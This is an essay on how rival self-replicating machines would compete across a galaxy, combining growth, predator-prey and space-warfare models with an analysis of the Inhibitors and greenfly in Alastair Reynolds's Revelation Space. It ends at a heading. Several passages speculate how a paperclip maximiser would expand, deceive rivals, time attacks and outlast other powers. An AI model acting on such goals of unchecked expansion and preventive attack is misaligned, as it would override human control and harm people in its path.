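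The outcome of a contest between two populations of probes depends on how fast each population travels, multiplies and dies. Unlike in a battle for one star, one side can lose almost everything without any fighting.

### How speed turns into territory

If probes spread from one star in every direction at speed v, and nobody opposes them, then after t years they have claimed a sphere with the volume

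V = 4/3 × π × (v × t)³

The volume that probes claim in a given time grows with the cube of their speed. A 25% advantage in speed, such as 0.5 of the speed of light against 0.4, therefore nearly doubles the territory, since (0.5/0.4)³ is about 1.95. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so once the probes have filled its thickness they can only spread sideways, and the ratio falls to (0.5/0.4)², or about 1.56.

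How much space self-replicating probes claim depends on their frontier's average speed, including stops. If stars are 5 light-years apart, probes that fly at 0.5 of light speed and take 10 years to build their successors advance one star every 20 years. Probes that fly at 0.4 of light speed but build in 5 years advance one star every 17.5 years, and in the same time claim about 1.5 times the volume. A machine that makes paperclips before it launches any probes expands later and ends up with fewer stars.

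Slower machines do worse still if they have a faster neighbour. Suppose the two start at the same time, 100 light-years apart, and spread at 0.4 and 0.5 of light speed, and that the faster probes can fly past stars the slower ones hold. The slower probes get 44 light-years towards their rival before they meet its frontier, and 400 light-years in the opposite direction before the faster ones overtake them. They end up in a closed pocket about 444 light-years across, and the faster probes take everything else.

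The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compared "Locusts", which want only to expand as quickly as possible, with "Eudaimonians", which also want to fill star systems with happy lives. The Locusts' advantage depends on how much this second aim slows the Eudaimonians down. The volume a population can claim in open space grows with the cube of its speed, so if the Eudaimonians lose only 1% of their speed, the Locusts claim about 3% more volume.

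### Haste at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gave an economic argument for expecting something like the Locusts at any frontier that has been moving for long enough. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because Hanson thought it hard to enforce property rights over empty stars against colonists who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Where there is no shortage of empty stars, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

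G = R / (C × A)

R is the stock of resources a colony has for seeds when it launches them, C is the amount of those resources that one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony has to launch for one to survive the journey.

If G were 2 at the frontier, a colony could launch its seeds a little earlier or send them a little further, and its line would survive even though it founded fewer than two new colonies. Its descendants would then pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would repeat until G fell to 1, when spreading any faster would make the line die out. At a stable frontier, each colony therefore grows enormously, uses what it has gained to make seeds, and on average replaces itself exactly once.

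A colony in this position will devote far more resources to making tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year and only one plain seed in a trillion survives, making the seeds twice as hard to destroy raises the survival rate to one in a million. The colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed, and none of those resources would produce paperclips, habitats or happy lives.

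Hanson's frontier is also wasteful because colonists at the front ignore material that supports only slow growth, and stragglers hurry to catch up. He therefore expected a long-colonised region to contain large unused resources and a few untouched stars. A maximiser's descendants could come back for these if they still wanted paperclips.

Selection can favour hasty colonists only if colonists differ. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate and that colonies are free to act on them. Hanson (2008) wrote that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. If every copy keeps the maximiser's original goal, the copies will hurry only if haste produces more paperclips in the end. They might still hurry a great deal with the greenfly nearby, but they would also return to use resources that the first colonists had skipped.

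*Space races* adds that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Very long flights would involve few generations and use only limited resources, but this strategy is not designed for speed, so competition could push colonists towards a different one. Hanson's colonists outrun one another but never attack. He also left out variation in how hard stars are to defend, and did not model two colonisation waves running into each other.

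### Predators and prey

Self-replicating probes contain refined metal. In 2005, Chyba and Hand suggested that some probes would mutate and start to take others apart, since this could be easier than mining. If these predators destroyed enough of the others, that might explain why astronomers have found no alien probes near the Sun, which is one version of the Fermi paradox.

Ecologists describe foxes and rabbits with the Lotka-Volterra equations, and the same equations can describe these machines. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

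dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change. Prey multiply at rate a when they are few, and stop when they reach the carrying capacity K, the largest number the star can support. Predators catch prey at a rate that depends on b and on how often the two meet. They turn each catch into new predators at a rate set by c, and break down at rate d.

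Let a = 1, K = 100, b = 0.1, c = 0.01 and d = 0.3. The predator population y is steady only when cx = d, so the prey population x settles at 30, rather than the 100 it would reach without predators. The prey population is steady only when a(1 − x/K) = by, so the predator population settles at 7. Both populations swing around these values at first, and near equilibrium each swing is about a ninth as large as the one before.

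The prey's final number doesn't depend on how rich the star is, as long as the predators survive. If K doubles to 200, the prey still settle at 30, and the extra material supports 8.5 predators instead of 7. If K is below 30, the predators can't find enough prey and die out, so prey are safest around a poor star.

### A network of stars

In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) applied equations of this kind to 500 stars in the region of the Milky Way thought most suitable for life. He joined the stars by the shortest set of links that connects them all, and gave each star its own populations. Probes flow along the links, more slowly where the stars are further apart.

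In the basic version, 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators start at one star, and every star can support up to 20,000 prey. Forgan then changed how readily probes leave a star (the outflow parameter) and let conditions vary from star to star.

| Conditions | Result across the network |
|---|---|
| The same everywhere, outflow 10⁻³ | Swings of about 9 million years die down to a steady state |
| The same everywhere, outflow 10⁻⁹ | Similar final totals, but only after 200–400 million years |
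| Prey growth rate varies from 0.5 to 2 | Swings continue, mostly with a period of about 8.8 million years |
| Carrying capacity varies from 5,000 to 30,000 | Smaller swings with no clear period |
| Outflow varies from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Predators and prey swing out of step at single stars but share one period overall |

Prey survived in large numbers in every case. Forgan reasonably concluded that predation doesn't explain the absence of visible probes, since even a few hundred probes around every star would leave the puzzle unsolved. With his basic values, though, the equations for a single star settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, so the prey reach only 5% of the 20,000 the star could support. A maximiser that had planned to build 20,000 factories there would fall far short of its goal.

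Forgan's predators can multiply only by eating prey, like foxes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely, because a mutant would probably keep its ancestors' ability to use raw material. They therefore gave the predators a second source of growth:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the predators' growth rate on raw material, and B is the small rate at which prey mutate into predators. The other letters correspond to a, b, c and d in the earlier model, but this model has no carrying capacity. In the main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, A is 0.95 and B is 0.01. The predators then grow at a rate of 0.75 without eating any prey. The prey decline whenever y exceeds (α − B)/β, or 1.98, and the predators pass that level and never fall below it again. The original probes die out, while the mutants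 keep multiplying about as fast as the originals would have.

The galaxy fills up with probes in both models, so they lead to the same answer to the Fermi paradox, but they differ greatly in what happens to the maximiser's goal. It survives in a reduced population in Forgan's model and disappears in the other. Chen and colleagues also noted that probes from separate civilisations would treat each other as resources. The paperclip maximiser and the greenfly could both mine, so the second model describes them better than the comparison with foxes and rabbits does. Neither model allows the machines to negotiate, flee or build defences, and any of these abilities would change the rates.

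### Why predators can't catch the frontier

Chen and colleagues' equations treat all the probes as if they were in one place. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, had already argued that distance protects the prey. Foxes can catch rabbits because rabbits rest, feed and wander, but probes at the frontier fly directly away from home at top speed, and a predator can hardly attack one between stars. When the prey stop to build copies, the predators behind them have to stop too. A predator that copied itself less often might overtake some of the prey, but only in one direction.

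If a predator appears east of the home star, the prey spreading west will reach the western edge of the galaxy before it can catch them. To the east, the predators may permanently keep the prey out of a region, which Wiley called a predator shadow. Predators could enclose the prey completely only if they arose independently on every side. He thought so many harmful mutations unlikely.

A head start keeps the prey ahead only if the predators are no faster. Prey with a 1,000-year start at 0.4 of light speed are 400 light-years ahead, and predators that average 0.5 will catch them after another 4,000 years. In Forgan's simulation, both populations started on the first star at the same time, so the prey had no head start. This helps to explain why his predators go wherever the prey go.

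The argument also shows only that the maximiser's frontier probes are safe. Its factories, which matter more to its goal, stay behind at stars the predators can reach. Wiley accepted that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually destroy defenceless prey once the prey had nowhere left to go, but he saw no reason to assume that prey would be defenceless.

### Copying errors and goal drift

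Mutant predators and Hanson's hasty colonists both start as copies that differ from their parents. Goal drift, a change of final goal through copying errors or self-modification, could therefore give the maximiser rivals even in a galaxy that no other machine had entered. The enemies in some games eat their relatives, but a drifted copy need not do so to be a rival. A copy that makes staples is as alien to the maximiser as the greenfly are, and it inherits exact knowledge of how the maximiser's weapons work.

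Wiley didn't expect accidents in replication to cause much drift. Filling the galaxy with probes would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) objected that a probe is not like a cell, because it would have many cell-like parts and complex software. They still agreed that the danger wouldn't stop every civilisation from building probes.

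Wiley's better argument is that engineers can check copies. A checksum is a number calculated from a block of data, and it almost always changes if the data do. A new probe with the wrong checksum would never start. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, proposed several layers of protection for a self-replicating machine on the Moon, including error-correcting codes and up to five copies of the machine's instructions, with differences between them resolved by majority vote.

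By a rough calculation, redundant copies of a probe's instructions could prevent almost all copying errors. If the instructions fill a trillion bits, 100 billion replications copy 10²³ bits. At one error in 10¹⁵ bits, a rate that Ellery and Eiben called desirable, that produces 100 million errors. If each probe instead carries five copies of its instructions, each only as accurate as human DNA, with one error in 100 million, a majority vote fails only when at least three copies are wrong at the same place. The probability of that is about 10 × (10⁻⁸)³, or 10⁻²³. The whole galaxy would then contain about one error, which would probably break the machine rather than give it a workable new goal.

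The calculation assumes that the five copies fail independently. A faulty copier could damage all of them in the same way, and Ellery and Eiben suspected that they had slowed evolution without stopping it. Some of their other safeguards don't suit a machine whose goal is to take the whole galaxy. A limit on the number of generations would also limit its territory. A kill switch that works by withholding salt supplied from Earth is useless at a star where the probe does its own mining. Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the machines from learning, but a probe that may meet the greenfly has to learn.

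Designers might also add a code that disables any mutant which no longer recognises its relatives, but this safeguard could make things worse. Chen and colleagues warned that linking foraging to recognition makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both, and so produce a predator that can feed only on the original probes. The total population would then rise and fall in cycles or level off. They preferred to keep the two functions separate, so that any predators could also mine and would replace the originals. This advice is sensible if designers want probes of some kind to spread, but a paperclip maximiser would much prefer the cycles, in which some of its own copies survive.

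Error correction doesn't prevent deliberate changes, such as rewriting a goal to win an ally. In the magazine Nautilus, Torres argued, partly from evolutionary biology, that settling space could make human annihilation more likely even if no other advanced species exists. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, dismissed this Hobbesian picture of conflict without a common ruler as largely flawed. For machines, the dispute depends a good deal on whether copies can keep the same goals, which people have never been able to ensure in their descendants.

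### Orders and treaties at the speed of light

Even copies with identical goals would find it hard to act together. Nicholson and Forgan simulated replicating probes in a region of up to 200,000 stars. If identical probes can't communicate, several may keep choosing the same stars and follow one another around the galaxy. To avoid this, the simulation gave every probe instant knowledge of where all the others had been and were going. They called this unrealistic, because real messages would take longer to arrive as the probes moved apart. Even with this knowledge, the probes took much longer than they should have to explore the last few stars, because their simple rules for choosing a destination worked badly together.

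Delay also makes treaties harder. If the maximiser and the greenfly are 100 light-years apart, an offer and its answer take 200 years. If the greenfly double their numbers every 50 years, they will be 16 times as numerous by the time the answer arrives. The maximiser also learns of a broken promise a century late, and a punitive fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 200 years to arrive. A side that cheats can therefore gain for 300 years before the fleet reaches it, although this may not be much to a machine that plans for billions of years.

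News of a treaty is also slow to reach probes already in flight. A probe that left a century ago at half the speed of light is 50 light-years away, and the news takes another 100 years to catch up with it. If the probe travels at 0.9 of light speed, the news takes 900 years. Until then, the probe goes on claiming stars that its parent may have given away. The machines could avoid some of this by building general rules for dealing with strangers into every probe before launch, but they would have to choose the rules before they knew whom they would meet, which is how incompatible commitments arise.

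### Attack and defence between the stars

Distance slows attackers as well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that defenders would usually have the advantage in a fully settled universe, though he warned that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. Rob Wiblin set out the argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He imagined two civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart, each controlling a galaxy, and considered three weapons.

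A laser beam arrives without warning. If an attacker could combine the output of a whole galaxy into a beam of 10³⁵ watts, it would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But from 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where stars and planets will be by then, but not where to find a habitat that changes course at random.

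Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than the light from their launch. For a distance D in light-years and a speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, the defender's warning in years is at most

D × (1/v − 1)

A projectile from the neighbouring galaxy travelling at 0.9 of light speed would give the defender up to about 278,000 years of warning. A small sideways push with a laser would be enough to make it miss, and would take far less energy than the launch.

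Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that invaders can't rely on finding equipment to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking and accelerate that fuel as well. With an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, a ship braking from 0.5 of light speed must start with a mass of 243 tonnes for each tonne it lands. From 0.4, it must start with 69. Peaceful settlers need the same fuel, so this is partly a limit on all fast travel, but invaders' exhaust also reveals their position for thousands of years while the defenders shoot at them.

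Wiblin concluded that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by converting its own galaxy and defending it than by invading another. He thought the most likely exception was an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake. Machines with mutually alien goals have no such motive, so this argument for peace applies especially well to them.

An anonymous online critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that diffraction would spread the laser beams. This is a serious problem for a single mirror. Infrared light from a mirror one kilometre wide would spread over a circle with a radius almost 200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun after travelling 2.5 million light-years. An array of lasers across a galaxy could keep the beam much narrower, if the attacker could keep them precisely synchronised. Diffraction mostly helps the defender, whose own lasers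 work at short range.

In Wiblin's account, the safest civilisation takes its stars apart and scatters billions of moving habitats, which uses energy less efficiently than building around the stars. A maximiser that does this is harder to hit but makes fewer paperclips. It must also find every hostile replicator that slips in, because a single survivor can build an army close to its targets. If the defender has a 99% chance of catching each intruder, its chance of catching all of 1,000 is less than one in 20,000. With a 99.99% chance for each, it is about 90%.

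The largest doubt is whether the defender's advantage holds over shorter distances. Wiblin said that it grows with distance, which implies that it is smaller between neighbouring stars. A projectile that crosses 5 light-years at 0.9 of light speed gives about 200 days' warning instead of 278,000 years, and the attacker's picture of its target is only 5 years old. At still shorter range the attacker may have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argued that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that states should defend themselves there by immediate counterattack. He was writing about states, whose forces are close together by these standards, so he and Millidge could both be right.

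Two machines in the same galaxy would start somewhere between these cases, with small colonies that have had no time to scatter or build sensors. Wiblin expected a brief settlement phase, a few million years long, to decide almost permanently who owns what. Secure possession would make later conquest less attractive, but it also raises the value of claiming empty stars early, which strengthens the pressure for speed that Hanson described. If a settled rival would be nearly impossible to remove, a machine also has a reason to attack before the rival settles, which is again the case for preventive war. In Reynolds's fiction, the Inhibitors go further and destroy species that develop interstellar travel.

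## The Inhibitors and the greenfly in Reynolds's Revelation Space

Reynolds, a physicist and astronomer at the European Space Agency until 2004, built the long history of his Revelation Space stories around the Inhibitors. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Reynolds, Alastair* describes the premise as a response to the Fermi paradox, since intelligent life is rare because the Inhibitors periodically cull it. The greenfly appear later in the history and have a quite different purpose, so the stories give a detailed account of two machine powers with different goals in the same galaxy.

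### From the Dawn War to the flight from the galaxy

About a billion years before people reach the stars, the galaxy's many starfaring civilisations fight over scarce resources in the Dawn War, which kills almost all of them. One group of survivors, originally warm-blooded land animals, merge with their machines and eventually become entirely mechanical. They predict that the Milky Way will collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about 3 billion years, which could leave both galaxies much less fit for life. They plan to limit the damage by moving stars.

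The survivors, now the Inhibitors, don't believe that organic species could cooperate on such a project. They think it will go best if intelligent life stays confined to separate star systems until the crisis is over, so they destroy any species that develops interstellar travel. About a million years ago they wiped out the Amarantin, a birdlike people on the planet Resurgam. In *Revelation Space* (2000), human explorers near Resurgam attract the Inhibitors' attention. In *Redemption Ark* (2002), the machines arrive, dismantle several moons, take material from a gas giant, and build a weapon that cuts into Resurgam's star and exposes its core. The radiation incinerates the planet.

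The Inhibitors overrun much of human space in *Absolution Gap* (2003). *Inhibitor Phase* (2021), set between 2780 and 2858, follows survivors who hide from the machines, which they call wolves, and search for a weapon to hold them off. People eventually get such weapons from the Nestbuilders, an alien race that hides between the stars. The Nestbuilders had advised people to hide there too, but people instead use the weapons to clear the Inhibitors from human space, set up buffer zones to keep them out, and enjoy a golden age of about 400 years.

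"Galactic North" tells how the greenfly got loose. In 2303, pirates ambush a starship carrying 20,000 frozen colonists and a cargo of greenfly. The captain, Irravel Veda, considers releasing the greenfly to take the pirate ship apart but decides against it. The pirates capture and torture her, and she gives up the activation codes, though she later has no memory of doing so. By 2931 the machines have malfunctioned around the star Ross 128 and turned its planets into habitats, and the inhabitants have apparently died trying to stop them. By 3354 the greenfly are spreading to other stars, and every attempt to contain them has failed. The habitats absorb starlight at the frequencies that chlorophyll uses, so the stars look green from a distance. A passage quoted in Reboil's *Galactic North* compares the stars to "lanterns in a forest".

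By 9730 the greenfly have destroyed most of human civilisation. A small group survives beside a pulsar. Around the year 40,000, they leave the galaxy in a hollowed-out asteroid, just ahead of an immense greenfly swarm.

Greenfly from Ross 128 could not have filled the Milky Way by then. Even at the speed of light, they would have spread less than 38,000 light-years, and the far edge of the galaxy is about twice as distant. The survivors could have fled across the galaxy instead, but like the prey in Wiley's argument, they would eventually have run out of places to go.

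### Two versions of life

The table compares Reynolds's machines with the paperclip maximiser.

| | Inhibitors | Greenfly | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | A galaxy that can support intelligent life after the collision | Habitats full of plants | Paperclips |
| Means | Moving stars and killing starfaring species | Copying themselves and breaking up planets | Whatever produces the most paperclips |
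| What the goal leaves out | Species that live before the collision | Anyone already living on the planets | Everything except paperclips |
| How the machine fails | It notices new species later and kills more widely | It builds where nobody wants habitats | It pursues a goal its designers chose badly |

The Inhibitors and the greenfly both promote life, in a sense, and neither would have to change what it does if told to "protect life". The Inhibitors have no wish to kill life in general and would presumably call themselves its guardians. But they kill people for the sake of life billions of years from now, and those people would never have agreed to die for it. The greenfly fill space with living things and destroy the societies that engineers designed them to serve.

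Raj (2025), in *Rewriting Humanity in the Stars*, calls the Inhibitors "not malicious but functional", which fairly describes their behaviour, and compares them with present fears about AI systems that escape human control. Raj also thinks they embody the possibility that intelligence itself is self-destructive and needs regulating, but their motive in the novels is narrower. They object to many independent species in one galaxy, because those species would fail to work together, but not to an intelligent species that stays at home.

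Their distrust makes some sense over such a long period. Suppose a species has a one in a million chance of abandoning an agreement in any thousand years. The chance that it will still be keeping the agreement after 3 billion years is about 5%. The chance that two such species will both still be keeping it is about 0.25%.

The same arithmetic applies to the Inhibitors, which also have to stay reliable for billions of years but have failed to. According to *Redemption Ark*, they were once less brutal, but their performance has declined and they now detect civilisations at a later stage. This makes them much more destructive, because a species that spreads at a steady speed in every direction occupies a thousand times as much space after 1,000 years as after 100. Nevil Clavain, an old soldier and one of the main characters, suspects that late detection explains their extreme violence and that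 their makers never intended it.

In *Inhibitor Phase*, Pinky, a genetically altered pig with human intelligence, gives a different diagnosis, calling the wolves "too dumb to realise their programming no longer makes any sense" (quoted in Letson, 2021, *Russell Letson Reviews Inhibitor Phase by Alastair Reynolds*). Another review, also titled *Inhibitor Phase*, similarly describes them as mindlessly devoted to their ancient purpose.

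If the orthogonality thesis is right, pursuing a goal that others find senseless is no evidence of stupidity. Pinky could still have a point, because killing is only an instrumental goal for the Inhibitors. Astronomers expect the real collision to do little harm to life, since stars are so far apart that very few would hit each other. If that were also true in the novels, an Inhibitor that understood the physics would have no reason to kill anyone. Better information can remove an instrumental goal, but no discovery about astronomy would give a paperclip maximiser a reason to stop making paperclips. If a machine kept killing after it learned that the collision was harmless, killing would have become one of its final goals.

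Bostrom's machine perfectly carries out the wrong goal its programmers gave it, whereas the greenfly malfunction after thieves steal them. "Galactic North" is therefore weak evidence about badly chosen goals and a better illustration of poor security. The magazine Strange Horizons read the story as suggesting that even a galactic culture can be destroyed by its own mistakes, and most of the mistakes in it are human. The ship carries self-replicating machines through pirate territory, and torturing one captain is enough to unlock them.

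### What the books establish and what readers infer

Reynolds did not plan this history as a single argument. In John Knych's interview *Alastair Reynolds*, he described the series as messy, inconsistent and sprawling, and said he had at first resisted calling it a series. He likes to leave much of the background unresolved and implied. He also said that each new story is harder to fit in, because it can easily conflict with something in an earlier one.

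The dates of the greenfly outbreak are hard to reconcile with a 400-year golden age. In "Galactic North", which Reynolds published a year before the first novel, the greenfly have already consumed one planetary system by 2931. The epilogue of *Absolution Gap* takes place around 3125, some 400 years after the novel's main events, and by then people are leaving their worlds because of the greenfly. *Inhibitor Phase* later placed the search for a weapon against the Inhibitors in the years up to 2858. If the golden age began after that, it would have ended in about 3260 or later, when the greenfly should already have been spreading for centuries. The accounts are consistent only if the golden age was shorter, or if people enjoyed most of it while a distant outbreak grew.

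People defeat the Inhibitors at the end of *Absolution Gap*, while Letson wrote of *Inhibitor Phase* that the machines can be slowed but not really beaten. Both can be true, since people drove the Inhibitors out of human space and then needed buffer zones against those that remained elsewhere.

The epilogue of *Absolution Gap* suggests that the Inhibitors had been suppressing the greenfly. *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)*, an online analysis by a reader who gives chapter references and separates evidence from speculation, also treats this as a suggestion. "Galactic North" attributes the outbreak to theft, torture and a malfunction. These explanations are compatible, because the malfunction explains why the outbreak started and the absence of the Inhibitors explains why nothing stopped it. But no plot summary or review describes a scene in which Inhibitors fight greenfly, so any account of what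 the two machines would do on meeting is largely inference.

There are two explanations for why people couldn't stop the greenfly. In the history of the series, the greenfly had absorbed features of Inhibitor technology and of the Melding Plague, an infection that takes over tiny machines and fuses them with living flesh. If the greenfly learned from the machines that suppressed them, each failed attempt to destroy them may have made them more resistant. The reader, who had not yet read "Galactic North" when writing the analysis, was puzzled that machines of apparently simple origin couldn't be stopped, and guessed that they had too large a head start.

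The reader's most ambitious inference is that the Shadows, beings in *Absolution Gap*, are fleeing the greenfly. The Shadows say that they come from another universe, that something very like the greenfly has consumed it, and that the weapons they tried against it only made matters worse. The resemblance could be a coincidence or the Shadows could be lying, but the reader favours the explanation that they are fleeing the greenfly itself. They would then be the remote descendants of people, speaking from millions of years in the future, and the greenfly would win almost everywhere.

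This is possible, but the argument depends partly on the conventions of storytelling. The reader dismisses coincidence because the novel seems to invite a connection, but that is evidence about Reynolds's intentions, and he has said that he leaves such things open. The main witnesses, the Shadows, are also unreliable, and in the novel a character named Aura suspects that they are lying about where they are. Reynolds once called "Galactic North" quite optimistic because it gives people thousands of good years and lets them survive the loss of their galaxy.

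### When two enemies hold each other down

Nolan (2019), in *Nostalgia for Infinity*, reads the first three novels as a series of fictional experiments on free will and quantum mechanics. Their treatment of rival machines can be read the same way, although a novelist chooses the result. In the interview with Knych, Reynolds said that AI in his books was a set of narrative ideas for creating moral conflicts, with no deeper thinking behind it, and that he would feel like a fraud if he claimed any authority on the subject. The stories can't confirm a theory of conflict, but they can show whether the events it predicts make sense when a plot follows them over thousands of years.

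The novels agree closely with that account on the causes of rivalry. The Dawn War begins over resources. The Inhibitors at Resurgam use moons and a gas giant as building material. Greenfly in the same system would have used them too, so machines with mutually alien goals would have been rivals without hating each other.

The stories are less convincing about why rivalry turns into war. The Dawn War destroyed nearly every civilisation that fought in it, and the known accounts don't explain why those civilisations failed to agree on a division of the galaxy instead. The Inhibitors concluded that separate species can't cooperate. They might equally have concluded that the galaxy needed better ways to make and enforce agreements despite secrecy or shifts in power, and a billion years would have been long enough to invent some.

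Most of the theory is about whether two machines will fight, but the stories add a third party. The Inhibitors hold down both people and the greenfly, so when people remove the Inhibitors, they also free their own competitor. The predator-prey equations have only one kind of prey, which recovers when the predators disappear. When two kinds of prey need the same planets, the faster breeder gains most. Similarly, on rocky seashores, mussels can crowd out other animals if the starfish that eat them disappear.

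Suppose that, after the Inhibitors are gone, people double the number of worlds they occupy every 100 years and the greenfly double their numbers every 20. Over a golden age of 400 years, people expand 16-fold and the greenfly about a million-fold. People could still deal with the greenfly early on, but that is also when they feel safest and could easily overlook a few machines. By the end, no human fleet could keep up with them.

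People may still have been right to fight the Inhibitors, who would otherwise have gone on killing them. A golden age followed by disaster is better than early extinction. The mistake was to take over the Inhibitors' territory without taking over the useful part of their work. Before removing one of two hostile powers, people needed to know what the other would do once it was gone and whether they could contain it themselves. If they couldn't, hiding between the stars, as the Nestbuilders advised, might have been better, because it would have left the Inhibitors in place to deal with the greenfly.

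### A deal with the Inhibitors

The reader suggests that once the greenfly are loose, people could make a deal in which the Inhibitors eliminate them, instead of fighting or fleeing. The reader thinks the Inhibitors would "probably be up for it" but doesn't develop the idea. It deserves to be taken seriously because the two sides have something to trade.

The Inhibitors want intelligent life confined to separate star systems. People could offer to stay in their own systems and give up starships, in return for their lives and the destruction of the greenfly. The Inhibitors could check part of this bargain from a distance, because in *Redemption Ark* they can detect the standard human starship engine. But a human faction called the Conjoiners had learned of this and started to build engines that were harder to detect. These engines helped people survive the war, but they also made a promise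 to stay at home less believable.

People would have no comparable way to check that the Inhibitors were keeping their side of the bargain. Once the greenfly were gone, the Inhibitors could go back to killing people who had given up their ships. This is a commitment problem, and the stories have no court or third party strong enough to enforce the bargain.

Whether a deal with the Inhibitors is worth the risk depends on the alternative. Suppose that fleeing the galaxy would save 5% of what human civilisation was worth, while a deal would save all of it if the Inhibitors kept their word and none of it if they didn't. The deal is then better than flight if the chance that they keep it is above 5%. During the golden age, when people seem to have no serious enemies, the same deal would need to be almost certain to hold. People would therefore be most willing to trust the Inhibitors when flight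 was the only alternative, which is also when people would have the least to offer in return.

A more modest arrangement might not need trust. If the Inhibitors already want the greenfly gone, people don't need to offer them anything in return. People only need to open the buffer zones on the side nearest the greenfly, let the Inhibitors through, and keep their own worlds defended. The danger is that the Inhibitors would attack people first. That would depend on which target seemed the greater threat to their plan, and by 3354 that should have been the greenfly.

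Other obstacles are practical. The nearest surviving Inhibitors might be hundreds of light-years away, so a reply to any request could come too late. The Inhibitors had also been getting worse at their task for millions of years and might no longer be able to change their policy. Because the greenfly had absorbed some of their technology, the Inhibitors might no longer be able to keep them in check.

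The stories include some bargaining. Irravel exchanges prisoners with the pirates, and the Nestbuilders supply people with weapons. The Shadows offer to destroy the Inhibitors in return for some living space, but Aura and her companions turn them down, partly because the Nestbuilders had exterminated an earlier species for dealing with the Shadows. In *Redemption Ark*, the Inhibitors explain their plan to Clavain through a woman whose mind they have taken over, and ask people to stop resisting. Clavain refuses because he doubts they are right about the collision and thinks their decline gives people a chance to win.

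This is the closest the novels come to a negotiation with the machines, and it fails for reasons that fit Fearon's account of war. The two sides disagree about the facts and the odds. The Inhibitors also ask for submission without offering anything Clavain could rely on. He doesn't make a counter-offer, such as a promise to settle no new systems while both sides study the collision.

### How a paperclip maximiser would fare

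The Inhibitors would probably treat a paperclip maximiser as they treat a starfaring species. They had apparently suppressed the greenfly, so being a machine wouldn't protect it. A young maximiser that launched probes to nearby stars would soon be fighting the Inhibitors, and it would lose because they have a billion-year head start and a weapon that can tear open a star.

The maximiser's best plan might be to wait. Spending a million years preparing at one star would use only about 0.03% of the time before the collision, and the Inhibitors' ability to detect newcomers would keep declining. Having a single goal makes waiting easier, since the maximiser has no citizens who want to explore. It would also be harder to lure. In *Revelation Space*, an archaeologist's obsession leads him to a device that the Inhibitors left to detect starfaring visitors. The maximiser would investigate such an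 object only if it might yield resources or useful knowledge, and could send a probe with no record of its origin.

The maximiser might also be a better partner for the Inhibitors than any organic species. The Inhibitors objected to species that would fail to cooperate on a project lasting billions of years, and a machine that never changes its goal is more predictable than people. It doesn't care where the stars are, so it could help move them in return for a share of the galaxy's dead planets. But the agreement would have a known end date, because the maximiser would eventually want the material that the Inhibitors were saving for life, and each side would have a reason to attack shortly before the other expected it. The Inhibitors might foresee this and refuse the agreement.

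How the maximiser could deal with the greenfly depends largely on how intelligent they are. In Reynolds's fiction they seem more like an infestation than a single agent that could bargain, and the known parts of their story include no negotiation. The maximiser could not threaten such machines, trade with them or agree on a border, but it could plan around them like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which suits a rival that only multiplies.

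The greenfly do seem to have predictable limits. They leave pulsars alone, because a pulsar gives too little light for plants and usually has too little matter around it for habitats. The maximiser needs no plants, so it could build a base at a pulsar, though it would have little matter to make into paperclips. The swarm that follows the last survivors out of the galaxy is harder to explain this way. One asteroid seems a small gain for so long a chase, which suggests either that the greenfly don't weigh effort against gain as a maximiser would or that they were chasing the survivors for some other reason.

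A clever maximiser might let the greenfly do some of its work. Breaking up an Earth-sized planet against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. The greenfly would supply that energy and leave the material in convenient orbits as habitats, which the maximiser could then take apart for their metal. But the greenfly would treat the paperclips as raw material for more habitats, so the maximiser would have to guard everything it made.

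The Melding Plague could reverse this advantage. It destroys or takes over tiny machines on contact, and the greenfly had absorbed some of its properties. A maximiser that spreads through self-replicating probes would consist largely of machinery that the plague could attack, so each raid on a habitat would risk carrying the infection back to the maximiser's other machines. The maximiser would be safer if it destroyed the greenfly while they occupied only one system, or if it left the Inhibitors in place until it was strong enough to do their work itself.

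## Other rival machines in fiction

The greenfly and the Inhibitors have different makers, but in Universal Paperclips, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz of New York University, the paperclip maximiser's most dangerous enemies are copies of itself. The player plays as the maximiser, fights these copies across the universe, and eventually receives an offer from them.

### A maximiser at war with its own copies

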